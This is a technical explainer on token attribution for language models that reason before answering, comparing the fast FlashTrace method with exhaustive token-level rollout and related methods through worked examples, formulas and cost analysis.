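# Exhaustive rollout and approximate token attribution: measuring and reporting the faithfulness lost for speed

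## Token attribution for models that reason before they answer

Token attribution explains a language model's output by giving each earlier token (a word or a fragment of one) a score for its contribution to a chosen piece of that output. A user can then see, for example, which sentence of a long contract an answer rests on. The computation grows quickly when a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers, so several groups have built faster methods. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these, FlashTrace, and compared it with the exhaustive procedure it approximates. The exhaustive procedure took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. FlashTrace performed somewhat worse on both measures of quality, but the paper concluded that it "matches" the slower method. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the two measures capture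 and on how large a loss is acceptable to the people who rely on the attribution scores.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position. This updated vector, called the hidden state, summarises the token at that position and its context. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

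Each layer updates the vector at each position using attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and at position *i* each head assigns an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ to every position *j* it can attend to, which in these models means *i* and all earlier positions. For each head, the weights at position *i* sum to one. The head also multiplies the vector at position *j* by two learned matrices to produce $v_j$, and position *i* receives $\alpha_{i,j} v_j$ from position *j*. The feed-forward network processes each position separately.

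Neither component replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector that leaves a layer at position *i* is

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h h_i^h + m_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that came in, $h_i^h$ the output of attention head *h*, and $m_i$ the output of the feed-forward network. Since the result is a sum, a researcher can take out one term and see how much the total changes, and the attribution methods behind FlashTrace start there. The attention weight alone would be a poor substitute. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a comma and 0.3 on a name, the name still adds the longer vector whenever its transformed vector is more than twice the length of the comma's.

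### Scores, and what makes them faithful

Pan and colleagues divide the full text into input tokens (the prompt), reasoning tokens (the model's intermediate text) and output tokens (its final answer). An attribution method takes a target span, the run of generated tokens to be explained, and scores every token before it. The aim is usually to explain the output in terms of the input. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "X1 = 4821", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" among pages of unrelated text and asks for the value of X3. The target span is the answer, 4821, and the three assignments should ideally receive some of the highest scores.

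An attribution that highlights the tokens where a person would look isn't necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote may well comment persuasively on another model's decisions, but nothing guarantees that its comments describe how that model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

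Readers can make the same mistake with a model's own written reasoning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a chain of thought may offer a plausible reason that is unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. They also caution that attribution scores often measure local sensitivity, and not necessarily the effect of a change that a person would care about. Researchers therefore test token scores by masking the high-scored tokens and recording how far the probability of the original output falls.

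Another common check compares the scores with evidence known in advance. Pan and colleagues' recovery rate is the share of known evidence tokens that fall in the top 10% of attributed input tokens. It resembles a plausibility measure, since researchers often quantify plausibility by overlap with human highlights, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The resemblance is incomplete because the designers of a synthetic test plant the evidence themselves. Pan and colleagues apply the measure only to examples that the model answered correctly, because they consider it meaningful only if the model used the evidence. A correct answer makes that likely but doesn't prove it. For example, if 4821 is the only number in the prompt, a model could return it without following the assignments.

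Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts. On this view, no sharp line separates faithful methods from unfaithful ones, and saying that a fast method matches a slow one means that the difference in their faithfulness is small.

### What reasoning text changes

The most obvious difficulty is the number of target tokens. A standard method computes the influence of *N* context tokens on one target token. To trace an answer back through *M* reasoning tokens, it must run once for each of them, so the work grows from order *N* to order *M·N*. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before a five-token answer, the method needs about 2,000 runs instead of five. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Pan and colleagues report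 that using it to explain a single 5,000-token generation can take over ten hours.

Attributing only the answer avoids those runs. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe earlier methods that scored each output token separately, set every score on generated text to zero, and summed the remaining scores on the prompt. This sum omits any influence the prompt had on the answer through the reasoning. In one of their examples, the second and third statements that a model generates draw on sentences 3 and 5 of its prompt, and direct attribution credits only those two sentences. When Walker and Ewetz also count influence that passes through the earlier statements, sentence 2 receives credit too. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already used.

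The part that drops out can be most of the total. In the X3 example, the model might write "X3 equals X2, X2 equals X1, X1 is 4821" before it answers, so the nearest copy of 4821 is in the line it has just written. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning tokens took roughly 80% of the attributed importance, and over 90% as the reasoning grew longer, which they describe as "absorbing" importance. The scores are valid as an account of direct influence, since each generated token does condition the next, but they are little help for finding which line of the prompt was responsible.

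Input tokens can still be ranked correctly when the reasoning tokens absorb most of the attribution. If the reasoning receives 0.90 of the total and three input tokens receive 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, rescaling those three scores to sum to one does not change their order. The ranking suffers only if the input tokens that contain the evidence have a smaller direct effect on the answer than irrelevant ones do.

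In a pilot study, Pan and colleagues gave the open model Qwen-3 8B Instruct a retrieval task from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text problems. They had the model answer once immediately and once after reasoning. It answered correctly both times, but the recovery rate fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it, even though the ranking left out all generated tokens.

This evidence is thinner than the main text suggests. Pan and colleagues disclose in an appendix that the pilot used one example from the validation set, so the drop has no measure of spread and may be peculiar to that prompt. They also name two different methods. In the main text, the method is AttnLRP, which passes relevance backward from the output to the input by a fixed rule for each operation in the network. In the appendix, the baseline in the recovery plot is perturbation, which masks pieces of the prompt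 and records the fall in the output's probability. Perhaps AttnLRP produced the plot of absorbed importance and perturbation produced the recovery plot, but they do not state this.

Which one they used matters, because perturbation is the method one would expect to fail here. If the line "X1 = 4821" is masked while the written reasoning stays in place, the model can still copy the number from its reasoning, so the probability of the answer may hardly change. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found support for this in a far larger test, reported in *DeltaTrace*, which proposes a rival to FlashTrace. They attributed the answer tokens in 400 variable-tracking examples (tasks of the X1, X2, X3 kind) that Pan and colleagues had released. Perturbation recovered 30% of the evidence. AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes (IFR), the single-target method that FlashTrace extends, each recovered 79%, although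 neither traces through the reasoning. FlashTrace recovered 77%.

On the same tasks Pan and colleagues had reported only 14 to 25% for IFR, against 51 to 76% for FlashTrace. Some of the discrepancy comes from budgets, since Liang and colleagues let the ranking select 20 or 30% of the tokens where the chain of assignments was long. In two of the four task settings, however, both groups used 10%:

| Evidence recovered (%) | 2 links, 3 chains: Pan and colleagues | 2 links, 3 chains: Liang and colleagues | 4 links, 1 chain: Pan and colleagues | 4 links, 1 chain: Liang and colleagues |
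|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 6.0 | 26.7 | 2.7 | 18.9 |
| IFR | 13.6 | 81.2 | 25.3 | 70.1 |
| AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 | 22.9 | 70.5 |
| FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 68.3 |

The main remaining difference is which tokens are ranked. Pan and colleagues rank all input tokens, while Liang and colleagues rank only those in the body of the passage, leaving out the question and instructions. Liang and colleagues also ran FlashTrace with three hops, while Pan and colleagues used one; a hop is one step of tracing importance from generated tokens back to earlier ones. When all input tokens were ranked, those in the question and instructions probably pushed the evidence out of the top 10% for IFR and AttnLRP, though neither group tested this directly. If this explanation is right, the reasoning receives most of the importance on these tasks without scrambling the ranking within the passage,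 and the pilot overstates the damage for methods other than perturbation.

Work on models that read images as well as text offers stronger evidence that absorption matters. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap in a picture is the critical evidence. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest single path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and summing over all paths raised it to 2nd, because its influence had spread thinly over words such as "wearing" and "badge". This is again a single example, chosen as an illustration, but the paper also reports what happens when path-summing is removed from the method. The test deletes high-scored image patches and measures the likelihood of the original response, which should be lower if the ranking is faithful. Without path-summing, the average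 likelihood was 0.362 rather than 0.327, and 0.273 rather than 0.187 when text tokens competed in the same ranking. These results may differ from the earlier ones because a number that the answer repeats word for word leaves a direct trace, while a cap that the model has paraphrased several times does not, though nobody has run both kinds of task side by side.

### Three meanings of "rollout"

The remedy for absorption is to trace importance back through the reasoning. Pan and colleagues call the most thorough way of doing this a rollout, though related work uses the word for other things.

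Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how information from the input reaches the upper layers. To account for the residual stream, it first averages each matrix with the identity matrix, which *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) writes as $\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$. As *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states, the product still omits the learned value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward networks.

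In studies of reasoning steps, a rollout is a new continuation that the model generates from some point in its reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) samples many rollouts and compares how often a later sentence appears when a given earlier sentence is present with how often it appears when a sentence with a different meaning replaces the earlier one.

From here on, unqualified "rollout" means chaining token-level attributions across generated tokens, the sense relevant to FlashTrace. Rollout attributes the output to the reasoning tokens, then attributes those to whatever came before them, carrying the scores back until they reach the prompt. Walker and Ewetz do this sentence by sentence to save time. Pan and colleagues' exhaustive rollout, the procedure that took 11.2 seconds, does it separately for every reasoning token.

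## How to compute the exhaustive token-level rollout

The exhaustive rollout begins with a table that has one row for each token the model generated. Each row shows how much every earlier token contributed to that token. The complete table contains every link needed to trace the answer back to the prompt.

### Scoring the sources of one token

To build the table, the researcher runs the model once on the complete text, including the reasoning and the answer it has already written. This run produces the hidden states and attention weights at every position. For each position and layer, Pan and colleagues store the vector that enters the layer, the vector after attention adds its output, and the vector after the feed-forward network adds its own. They also store the attention weights. The remaining steps use only these values, so the model doesn't have to run again.

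Next, the researcher splits each stored vector into its residual, attention and feed-forward parts, then splits the attention part by head and source token. The feed-forward output counts as a single contribution from the position itself.

The model also normalizes each vector before attention uses it, roughly by dividing the vector by its own size. Pan and colleagues instead multiply the vector by fixed factors taken from the original run. This reproduces the stored vectors but doesn't account for how the factors would change if part of a vector were missing.

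A proximity score then measures how much a contribution *z* matters to the vector *y* that it helped to form:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\right)$$

The L1 norm $\|y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *y*. The score is therefore the amount by which this sum falls when *z* is subtracted, or zero if it doesn't fall. Suppose *y* is (3, −1, 2), with an L1 norm of 6, and three contributions add up to it:

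| Contribution *z* | What remains, *y* − *z* | L1 norm of the remainder | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (4, −1, 2) | 7 | 0 |

The last contribution opposed the final vector, but the floor at zero drops it from the scores. The scores also add up to 7, not 6, so they have to be rescaled before they can be read as shares.

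Proximity scores come from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-Token Interactions), which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà proposed in 2022. Pan and colleagues consider the L1 norm more robust than the alternatives for transformer vectors, which tend to cluster in a few directions. The Euclidean norm squares each entry, so a few very large entries can dominate it.

Ferrando and Voita built on ALTI in *Information Flow Routes* (2024), which gave IFR its name. Their method represents the model's computation as a graph and weights the connections by proximity. It needs only the text under study, while path patching, an older way to find the important parts of a model, compares two inputs that differ in one small detail. Such a pair is hard to construct for 2,000 tokens of reasoning. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both techniques, lists working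 without a pair as an advantage of IFR. It also notes that IFR tends to find larger circuits made of more generic components.

To combine the layers, Pan and colleagues divide each source token's score at a layer by the sum of all the token scores and the residual's score at that layer. Suppose two source tokens score 3 and 1 at a layer where the residual scores 6. They receive 0.3 and 0.1. At another layer with the same token scores but a residual score of 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. A layer that mostly passes its input along therefore counts for less. Adding the two layers gives 0.9 and 0.3, and rescaling to a total of one gives 0.75 and 0.25. The written description leaves the feed-forward score out of the division, but the pseudocode includes it.

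Two implementations could also differ in how they number positions. A model predicts the token at position *t* from the hidden state at position *t* − 1. To explain why the model produced that token, the researcher should score the vectors at *t* − 1, which contain nothing from position *t* or later. Pan and colleagues sum over the positions of the target span in their equations and don't mention this shift.

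### Chaining the table back to the prompt

Scoring every generated token in the same way completes the table. The small example below has two prompt tokens, *a* and *b*, two reasoning tokens, *t1* and *t2*, and a one-token answer, *o*. Each row sums to one.

| Token explained | from *a* | from *b* | from *t1* | from *t2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t1* | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| *t2* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
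| *o* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Direct attribution looks only at the last row. It discards the 0.9 that went to the reasoning and finds a tie between *a* and *b*. The exhaustive rollout redistributes that 0.9. It follows every route from the answer to the prompt, multiplies the weights along each route, and adds up the routes that end at the same input token:

| Route back from *o* | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* |
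|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Through *t1* | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.270 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.030 |
| Through *t2* | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.060 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.120 |
| Through *t2*, then *t1* | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042 |
| Total | 0.758 | 0.242 |

So *a* was responsible for about three quarters of the answer. Half of its credit came through the longest path, which a trace that stopped after one hop through the reasoning would miss.

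For a longer text, matrices give the same sum more compactly. Let *d* be the answer's direct weights on the input tokens and *r* its weights on the *M* reasoning tokens. Let *B* be the block of the table that links reasoning tokens to input tokens, and *R* the block that links reasoning tokens to one another. The input scores are

$$s = d + r\left(I + R + R^2 + \dots + R^{M-1}\right)B$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The term with *I* covers routes through one reasoning token, the term with *R* covers routes through two, and so on.

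The sum stops because each token depends only on earlier ones. Every step along a route moves to an earlier token, so a route can pass through at most *M* reasoning tokens. *R* has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, so $R^M$ and all higher powers are zero, and the bracketed sum equals $(I - R)^{-1}$ exactly. In the example, *R* has a single nonzero entry, 0.7, and $R^2$ is zero.

If an implementation gives a token some credit for itself, the matrix has nonzero diagonal entries and its powers shrink without ever reaching zero. The researcher can set the diagonal to zero and rescale each row to sum to one. This gives the same scores as the infinite sum, because a token eventually passes on the credit it gave itself in the same proportions as the rest.

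Each reasoning token is either on a route or not, so *M* reasoning tokens allow $2^M$ routes from the answer to each input token, which is four in the example and about a million for 20 tokens. Real reasoning has too many routes to list one by one, but a single backward sweep gives the same result. The sweep starts with the last reasoning token, distributes its credit to earlier tokens according to its row, and then moves to the token before it. In the example, *t2* has 0.6, of which 0.06 goes to *a*, 0.12 to *b* and 0.42 to *t1*. This brings *t1* to 0.72, of which 0.648 goes to *a* and 0.072 to *b*. With the direct 0.05 each, the totals for *a* and *b* are again 0.758 and 0.242. No credit is lost, because each row sums to one.

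Answers usually have several tokens, and a later one can depend on an earlier one ("Coolidge" after "Martha"). The earlier answer tokens therefore need rows in the table, and the sweep includes them just as it includes reasoning tokens. The researcher repeats the sweep for each answer token and averages the results.

### What the table costs

Pan and colleagues estimate that attributing *M* target tokens one at a time takes on the order of *L·M·N·D* operations, where *L* is the number of layers, *N* the length of the text and *D* the number of entries in each vector. The transformed vector $v_j$ is the same for every target, so a careful implementation computes it once per layer. The proximity score has to be recomputed for each target because the target vector and the weighting of the contribution both change, and each comparison uses all *D* entries.

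A prompt of 1,000 tokens followed by 2,000 tokens of reasoning gives about 4 million pairs to score, because the first reasoning token has 1,000 tokens before it and the last has 2,999. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, scoring them takes more than 500 billion entry-by-entry operations, and more if each attention head gets its own score. Once the table of scores exists, chaining them in the backward sweep adds little computation, since it needs only one multiplication per pair, or about 4 million.

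For this reason, Pan and colleagues' estimate for their exhaustive rollout, on the order of *M* attribution passes per hop, is higher than necessary for a trace with several hops. The row for *t1* is the same whether credit reaches *t1* directly from the answer or through *t2*. Only the amount of credit changes, and the row can be multiplied by that amount. A researcher who keeps the table can therefore follow ten hops with the same *M* passes as one. FlashTrace, by contrast, needs a new pass for each hop because it merges the reasoning tokens into one target, with weights that change from hop to hop.

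The released software suggests that its developers built the table all at once. The documentation of *FlashTrace*, the package that accompanies the paper, lists a method named "ifr-matrix", and the code can return the scores for all generated positions as a single matrix. The documentation doesn't explain the method or state whether the published rollout used it. If the published rollout repeated its passes at every hop, the procedure could run faster than the reported 11.2 seconds.

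Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The finished table takes only 16 megabytes, at four bytes for each of its 4 million numbers, but the attention weights take about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each for a text of 3,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Pan and colleagues tested a version of FlashTrace that recomputes each layer's weights when needed and then discards them. On a 4-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token context, this cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB but raised the time from 1.98 to 2.81 seconds. An exhaustive rollout could save memory the same way if it scored every target at one layer before moving to the next. It should also avoid holding the contribution vectors for all pairs at once, which would take over 30 gigabytes for a single layer in the 3,000-token example.

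### What "exact" means

Pan and colleagues call the rollout "an exact (albeit expensive) trace of influence" and a theoretical upper bound on approximation quality. Given the table, the chaining is exact because it includes every route and merges no tokens. They don't report how many hops their rollout followed, but they describe it as the full product of the token-to-token matrices, which implies that it followed them all.

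The entries in the table are IFR scores, which are based on proximity. In the same paper, Pan and colleagues explain that proximity measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not a direct causal effect. The rollout chains these scores exactly, so it inherits any flaws in them.

Holding the normalization factor fixed is one source of error. Many models normalize a vector by dividing it by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the vector (3, 4), this divisor is 3.54, and the second entry becomes 1.13. If the contribution (3, 0) were removed, the remaining vector (0, 4) would have a divisor of 2.83, and the second entry would rise to 1.41. With the original factor held fixed, it stays at 1.13, a fifth too low. Pan and colleagues argue that such errors don't build up with depth, because every layer uses factors from its own activations. They also cite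 the close agreement between FlashTrace and the exhaustive rollout, but this can't confirm their argument because both methods use the same fixed factors and would share the same error.

Proximity also keeps the attention weights fixed. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.6 and that token is removed, the other weights must grow to 2.5 times their size to sum to one again. Proximity only subtracts the token's contribution and leaves everything else unchanged.

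The table can also credit a token for information that came from earlier tokens. By the middle layers, for example, the vector at a full stop may hold a lot of information about the sentence before it. Because the layer scores are added up, the table credits this information to the full stop, and the rollout goes no further once it reaches an input token. ALTI handles this by multiplying its tables from layer to layer, which passes credit for a late hidden state back to the tokens that contributed to it.

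Finally, every row must sum to one. When a model writes "Paris is the capital of France" from memory, the fact comes mainly from its training, but the row still divides all the credit among earlier tokens.

For these reasons, the rollout is an upper bound only on how closely a fast method can reproduce the rollout itself. A faster method could still predict the effect of masking tokens more accurately, since the rollout's errors aren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible. *The Same But Different* offers some support for IFR scores in general. Except where it notes otherwise, it found that its main claims were supported by both IFR and path patching, which, unlike IFR, intervenes on the model. However, that study examined how models process different languages, not long reasoning.

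### Attention rollout and CAGE

Multiplying tables of influence goes back to Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout of 2020. Attention rollout follows influence down through the layers, whereas the exhaustive rollout follows it back through the generated tokens. Attention rollout also gives the residual stream a fixed half share regardless of the size of the residual vector, while a proximity score depends on that size.

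The two methods also stop in different places. Attention rollout traces an answer down to the first layer and ends at the tokens of the whole text, including the reasoning tokens. The exhaustive rollout adds the links that attention rollout lacks, from each reasoning token to whatever made the model write it.

Walker and Ewetz added them a few weeks before FlashTrace appeared, in December 2025, with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE accepts any method that can score the sources of a single token. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales each row to sum to one, and treats the table as a graph in which every connection runs from an earlier token to a later one. With *A* as the full table, including empty rows for the prompt, the total influence is

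$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

which is the same path sum as before. Their paper also gives a formula for a single token, and a literal reading of it goes wrong. It adds to the token's own row the rows of its predecessors, weighted by the original entries, which covers only routes with at most one token in between. In the four-token example it would give 0.38 to *a* and 0.20 to *b*, a total of 0.58, although Walker and Ewetz state that the prompt scores sum to one. The formula works if the weights are updated during the sweep, as its descending index suggests.

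In Walker and Ewetz's experiments, CAGE chains sentences instead of tokens. This saves a lot of time when the underlying method masks parts of the text, because it can mask a whole sentence at once. It saves less time with gradient methods, because Walker and Ewetz first compute the full token-to-token table and then average it over each pair of sentences.

Sentence-level chaining can also credit the wrong text. Suppose a model reasons, "The film came out in 2004 and its director was Martha Coolidge", and then answers a question about the director's first name. The answer depends on "Martha", but the sentence also drew on the line of the prompt with the release date, so sentence-level chaining credits that line too. Token-level chaining can separate the source of the name from the source of the date.

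Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying methods. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and answering multi-step questions from MoreHopQA. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score, highest first, and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on the facts and MoreHopQA tasks and 16% on arithmetic.

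In their abstract, Walker and Ewetz claim average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. That figure matches the gains in a different measure, attribution coverage, which they computed only for the arithmetic problems. This measure counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE scored better in 17 of the 20 coverage comparisons.

The improvements in all 120 comparisons also vary widely in size. RISE, a deletion test, averages the output's probability over the deletions, so lower is better. For Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA, CAGE lowered the RISE score of perturbation from 0.305 to 0.230. For the same model on the facts task, it lowered the score of context length probing from 0.185 to 0.184. Context length probing also masks sentences, but it measures the shift in the model's whole next-token distribution. Scores on the facts task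 had a standard deviation of 0.10 over 500 examples, so the standard error of each average is about 0.004 and the second difference may well be noise.

It makes sense that perturbation gained so much, because perturbation misses a link when the written reasoning stays in place, and chaining restores it. IFR was not one of the five methods. Even without chaining, it recovered at least twice as much of the evidence as perturbation in the variable-tracking tests by Pan and colleagues. Chaining IFR scores may therefore help less than these results suggest.

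Walker and Ewetz also tested whether the rescaling matters, using Qwen 3 8B on 100 MoreHopQA examples. It clearly did for perturbation, where RISE worsened from 0.186 with the full method to 0.212 without row rescaling and 0.214 when negative scores were also kept. Perturbation scores are drops in log-probability and can be well above one, so a chain of three links worth 4 each multiplies to 64 and outweighs everything else. Negative scores add another problem because they can flip the sign of the credit at each link. With a method that combines attention and gradients, the three versions scored 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354. The version without row rescaling was slightly better there, although Walker and Ewetz write that relaxing either rule "consistently degrades performance".

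## How span-wise aggregation saves computation and where it loses information

The exhaustive rollout spends nearly all its time comparing vectors, one pair of tokens at a time. FlashTrace avoids most of these comparisons by adding up the target vectors and scoring each source token against the sum. The addition is exact, but the method loses information when it scores the sum, and again if it stops tracing before all the credit has reached the prompt.

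### One pass for many targets

FlashTrace starts from the same stored hidden states and attention weights as the exhaustive rollout. It takes a target span *S*, such as the tokens of the answer, and gives each target token *i* a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the first pass. At each layer it adds up the weighted target vectors:

$$Y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the vector at position *i* after attention has added its output. The method also needs the total that each source token *j* contributed to the span. Within one attention head, *j* contributes $\alpha_{i,j} v_j$ to target *i*, so the total is

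$$Z_j = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \left(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{i,j}\right)$$

The vector $v_j$ depends only on the source token, so it can move outside the sum, leaving only numbers to add. Suppose three answer tokens put attention weights of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10 on the word "Paris" in the prompt. Separate attribution scales the vector for "Paris" three times and compares each result with its own target. FlashTrace adds the weights to get 0.35, then scales the vector once and makes one comparison, as it would with 2,000 targets.

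That comparison is the proximity score of $Z_j$ for $Y$. FlashTrace also sums the residual and feed-forward parts over the span and scores them the same way. It then rescales and combines the layers as in the exhaustive rollout.

### Following the credit through the reasoning

The pass over the answer assigns much of the credit to reasoning tokens. For the next hop, FlashTrace uses the whole reasoning text as the target span and weights each reasoning token by its score from that pass. A token with a high score contributes heavily to the new sum, and one that scored zero contributes nothing. The vector $v_j$ can still be factored out of the sum because these weights are also scalars.

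Every pass returns scores that add up to one, however much credit it started with. The method therefore has to shrink the later passes before adding them. Let $A^{(k)}$ be the scores that pass *k* gives to the input tokens and $\rho_k$ the share of its credit that lands on reasoning tokens. Pan and colleagues number the pass over the answer 0, and combine the passes as

$$A = A^{(0)} + \rho_0 A^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1 A^{(2)} + \dots$$

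In the four-token example, the passes look like this if the scores for a merged target are the weighted average of the scores for its parts:

| Pass | Target | *a* | *b* | *t1* | *t2* | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *o* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 *t1* + 0.6 *t2* | 0.367 | 0.167 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | *t1* | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

After one hop, *a* has 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.367 = 0.38 and *b* has 0.20. The remaining 0.42 is still on *t1*. A second hop sends it to the prompt and brings the totals to 0.758 and 0.242, exactly as in the exhaustive rollout.

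The same holds for longer texts. Call the scoring linear if the scores for a merged target always equal that weighted average. Pass 0 then gives the input tokens *d* and the reasoning tokens *r*. After its discount, pass 1 adds *rB* to the input scores and leaves *rR* on the reasoning tokens. Pass 2 adds *rRB*, and after *K* hops the input scores are

$$s_K = d + r\left(I + R + \dots + R^{K-1}\right)B$$

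This is the exhaustive formula cut off after *K* terms. If no token receives credit for itself, $R^M$ is zero and the sum is complete after *M* hops. With linear scoring and unlimited hops, the fast and exhaustive traces would therefore match.

That result assumes a one-token answer. Pan and colleagues' pseudocode carries forward only the credit on reasoning tokens and keeps only the credit on input tokens. If "Coolidge" depends on "Martha" in the same answer, the credit that pass 0 assigns to "Martha" is lost. Including earlier answer tokens in the next target would fix this with almost no extra computation.

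### What the merged pass costs

Scoring *M* targets separately, as the exhaustive rollout does, takes on the order of *L·M·N·D* operations. At each layer FlashTrace first adds up attention weights, which takes *M·N* additions of single numbers. It then compares *N* source vectors with the summed target, at *D* operations each. The total is

$$L\,(M N + N D) = L\,N\,(M + D)$$

and the ratio of the two costs is

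$$\frac{L\,M\,N\,D}{L\,N\,(M + D)} = \frac{M D}{M + D}$$

For 200 target tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, this predicts a speedup of about 191. The length of the text and the number of layers cancel out. The predicted speedup is close to *M* for short targets and never exceeds *D*, however long the target is.

Pan and colleagues give FlashTrace's cost as O(*N*) when comparing it with the rollout, meaning that it grows in proportion to the length of the text. Their conference abstract also describes a reduction from quadratic to linear cost. Both statements omit the *M·N* term, which they keep in their full analysis but call negligible in practice. This term is about 5% of the count with 200 target tokens, a third with 2,000, and more than half beyond 4,096. The reasoning is part of the text, so *M*, the number of target tokens, usually grows along with *N*, and the cost of a long enough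 trace is still quadratic. O(*N*) therefore describes the case where *M* is small compared with the length of the vectors.

The published timings also grow faster than linearly with context length. On HotpotQA, a question-answering task that requires facts from several passages, FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds with a context of 2,048 tokens and 9.12 seconds with 4,096, which is about 2.5 times as long for twice the context.

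### Why measured speedups fall short

Pan and colleagues' headline speedup of more than 130 times comes from a test with 100 input tokens and 5,000 generated tokens. IFR, which scored each generated token separately, took over 38 minutes, while FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds. The formula predicts a speedup of about 2,250 times for this test. In the comparison with the exhaustive rollout, the times were 11.2 and 0.72 seconds, a ratio of 15.6. The formula would predict that ratio for a target of only 16 tokens.

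Work that both methods share accounts for some of the shortfall. If the ratio for scoring alone is 191 and both methods also spend 0.665 seconds on other work, then the exhaustive rollout takes 10.535 seconds for scoring, FlashTrace takes 0.055 seconds, and the overall ratio is 15.6. Nobody has published such a breakdown, but the example shows that less than a second of shared work can reduce the ratio this much.

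The formula omits at least one large shared computation. To obtain $v_j$, the software multiplies each source vector by the value and output matrices, which takes roughly $D^2$ multiplications per layer, or 17 million for a vector with 4,096 entries. Comparing the result with 200 separate targets takes only 0.8 million operations, or 26 million if each of 32 heads gets its own score. Graphics processors are much faster at multiplying matrices than at comparing vectors, so these counts don't translate directly into seconds. Still, if an exhaustive implementation reuses $v_j$, merging saves less than the formula implies.

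The complexity analysis also multiplies the computation for one pass by *K*, but *K* hops require *K* + 1 passes because the answer needs one too. Pan and colleagues used one hop in all their main experiments, which requires two passes. Cutting the number of operations by a factor of 191 also rarely cuts the time by as much, because a graphics processor can work on many targets at once and a small job may leave much of it idle.

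FlashTrace's speed advantage shrinks when the slower method has few target tokens. In the HotpotQA timings, IFR attributed only the tokens of the final answer, while FlashTrace attributed the answer and then traced the reasoning. IFR took 5.10 seconds at 2,048 tokens and 12.71 at 4,096, and FlashTrace was only about 1.4 times as fast. AttnLRP was faster than either, at 1.19 and 2.63 seconds, but did much worse on the deletion tests. The timings are fair to how people would run each method, but the methods do different amounts of work, so a speedup is informative only if the number of target tokens and hops is reported for each method.

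Pan and colleagues state that FlashTrace's working memory grows with *N* + *D* and doesn't depend on the target's length. Their estimate leaves out the attention weights, which take space proportional to $L N^2$ unless the software recomputes them layer by layer.

### Credit left behind by a short trace

Stopping after one hop leaves 0.42 of the credit unresolved in the four-token example. In general, the unresolved credit after *K* hops is the product of $\rho_0$ to $\rho_K$. Further hops can only add to the input scores, and under linear scoring no score can rise by more than this product. Here *a* could end up between 0.38 and 0.80. Because *a* leads *b* by only 0.18, one hop doesn't guarantee that *a* will stay ahead. If the lead were larger than the unresolved credit, their order would be final.

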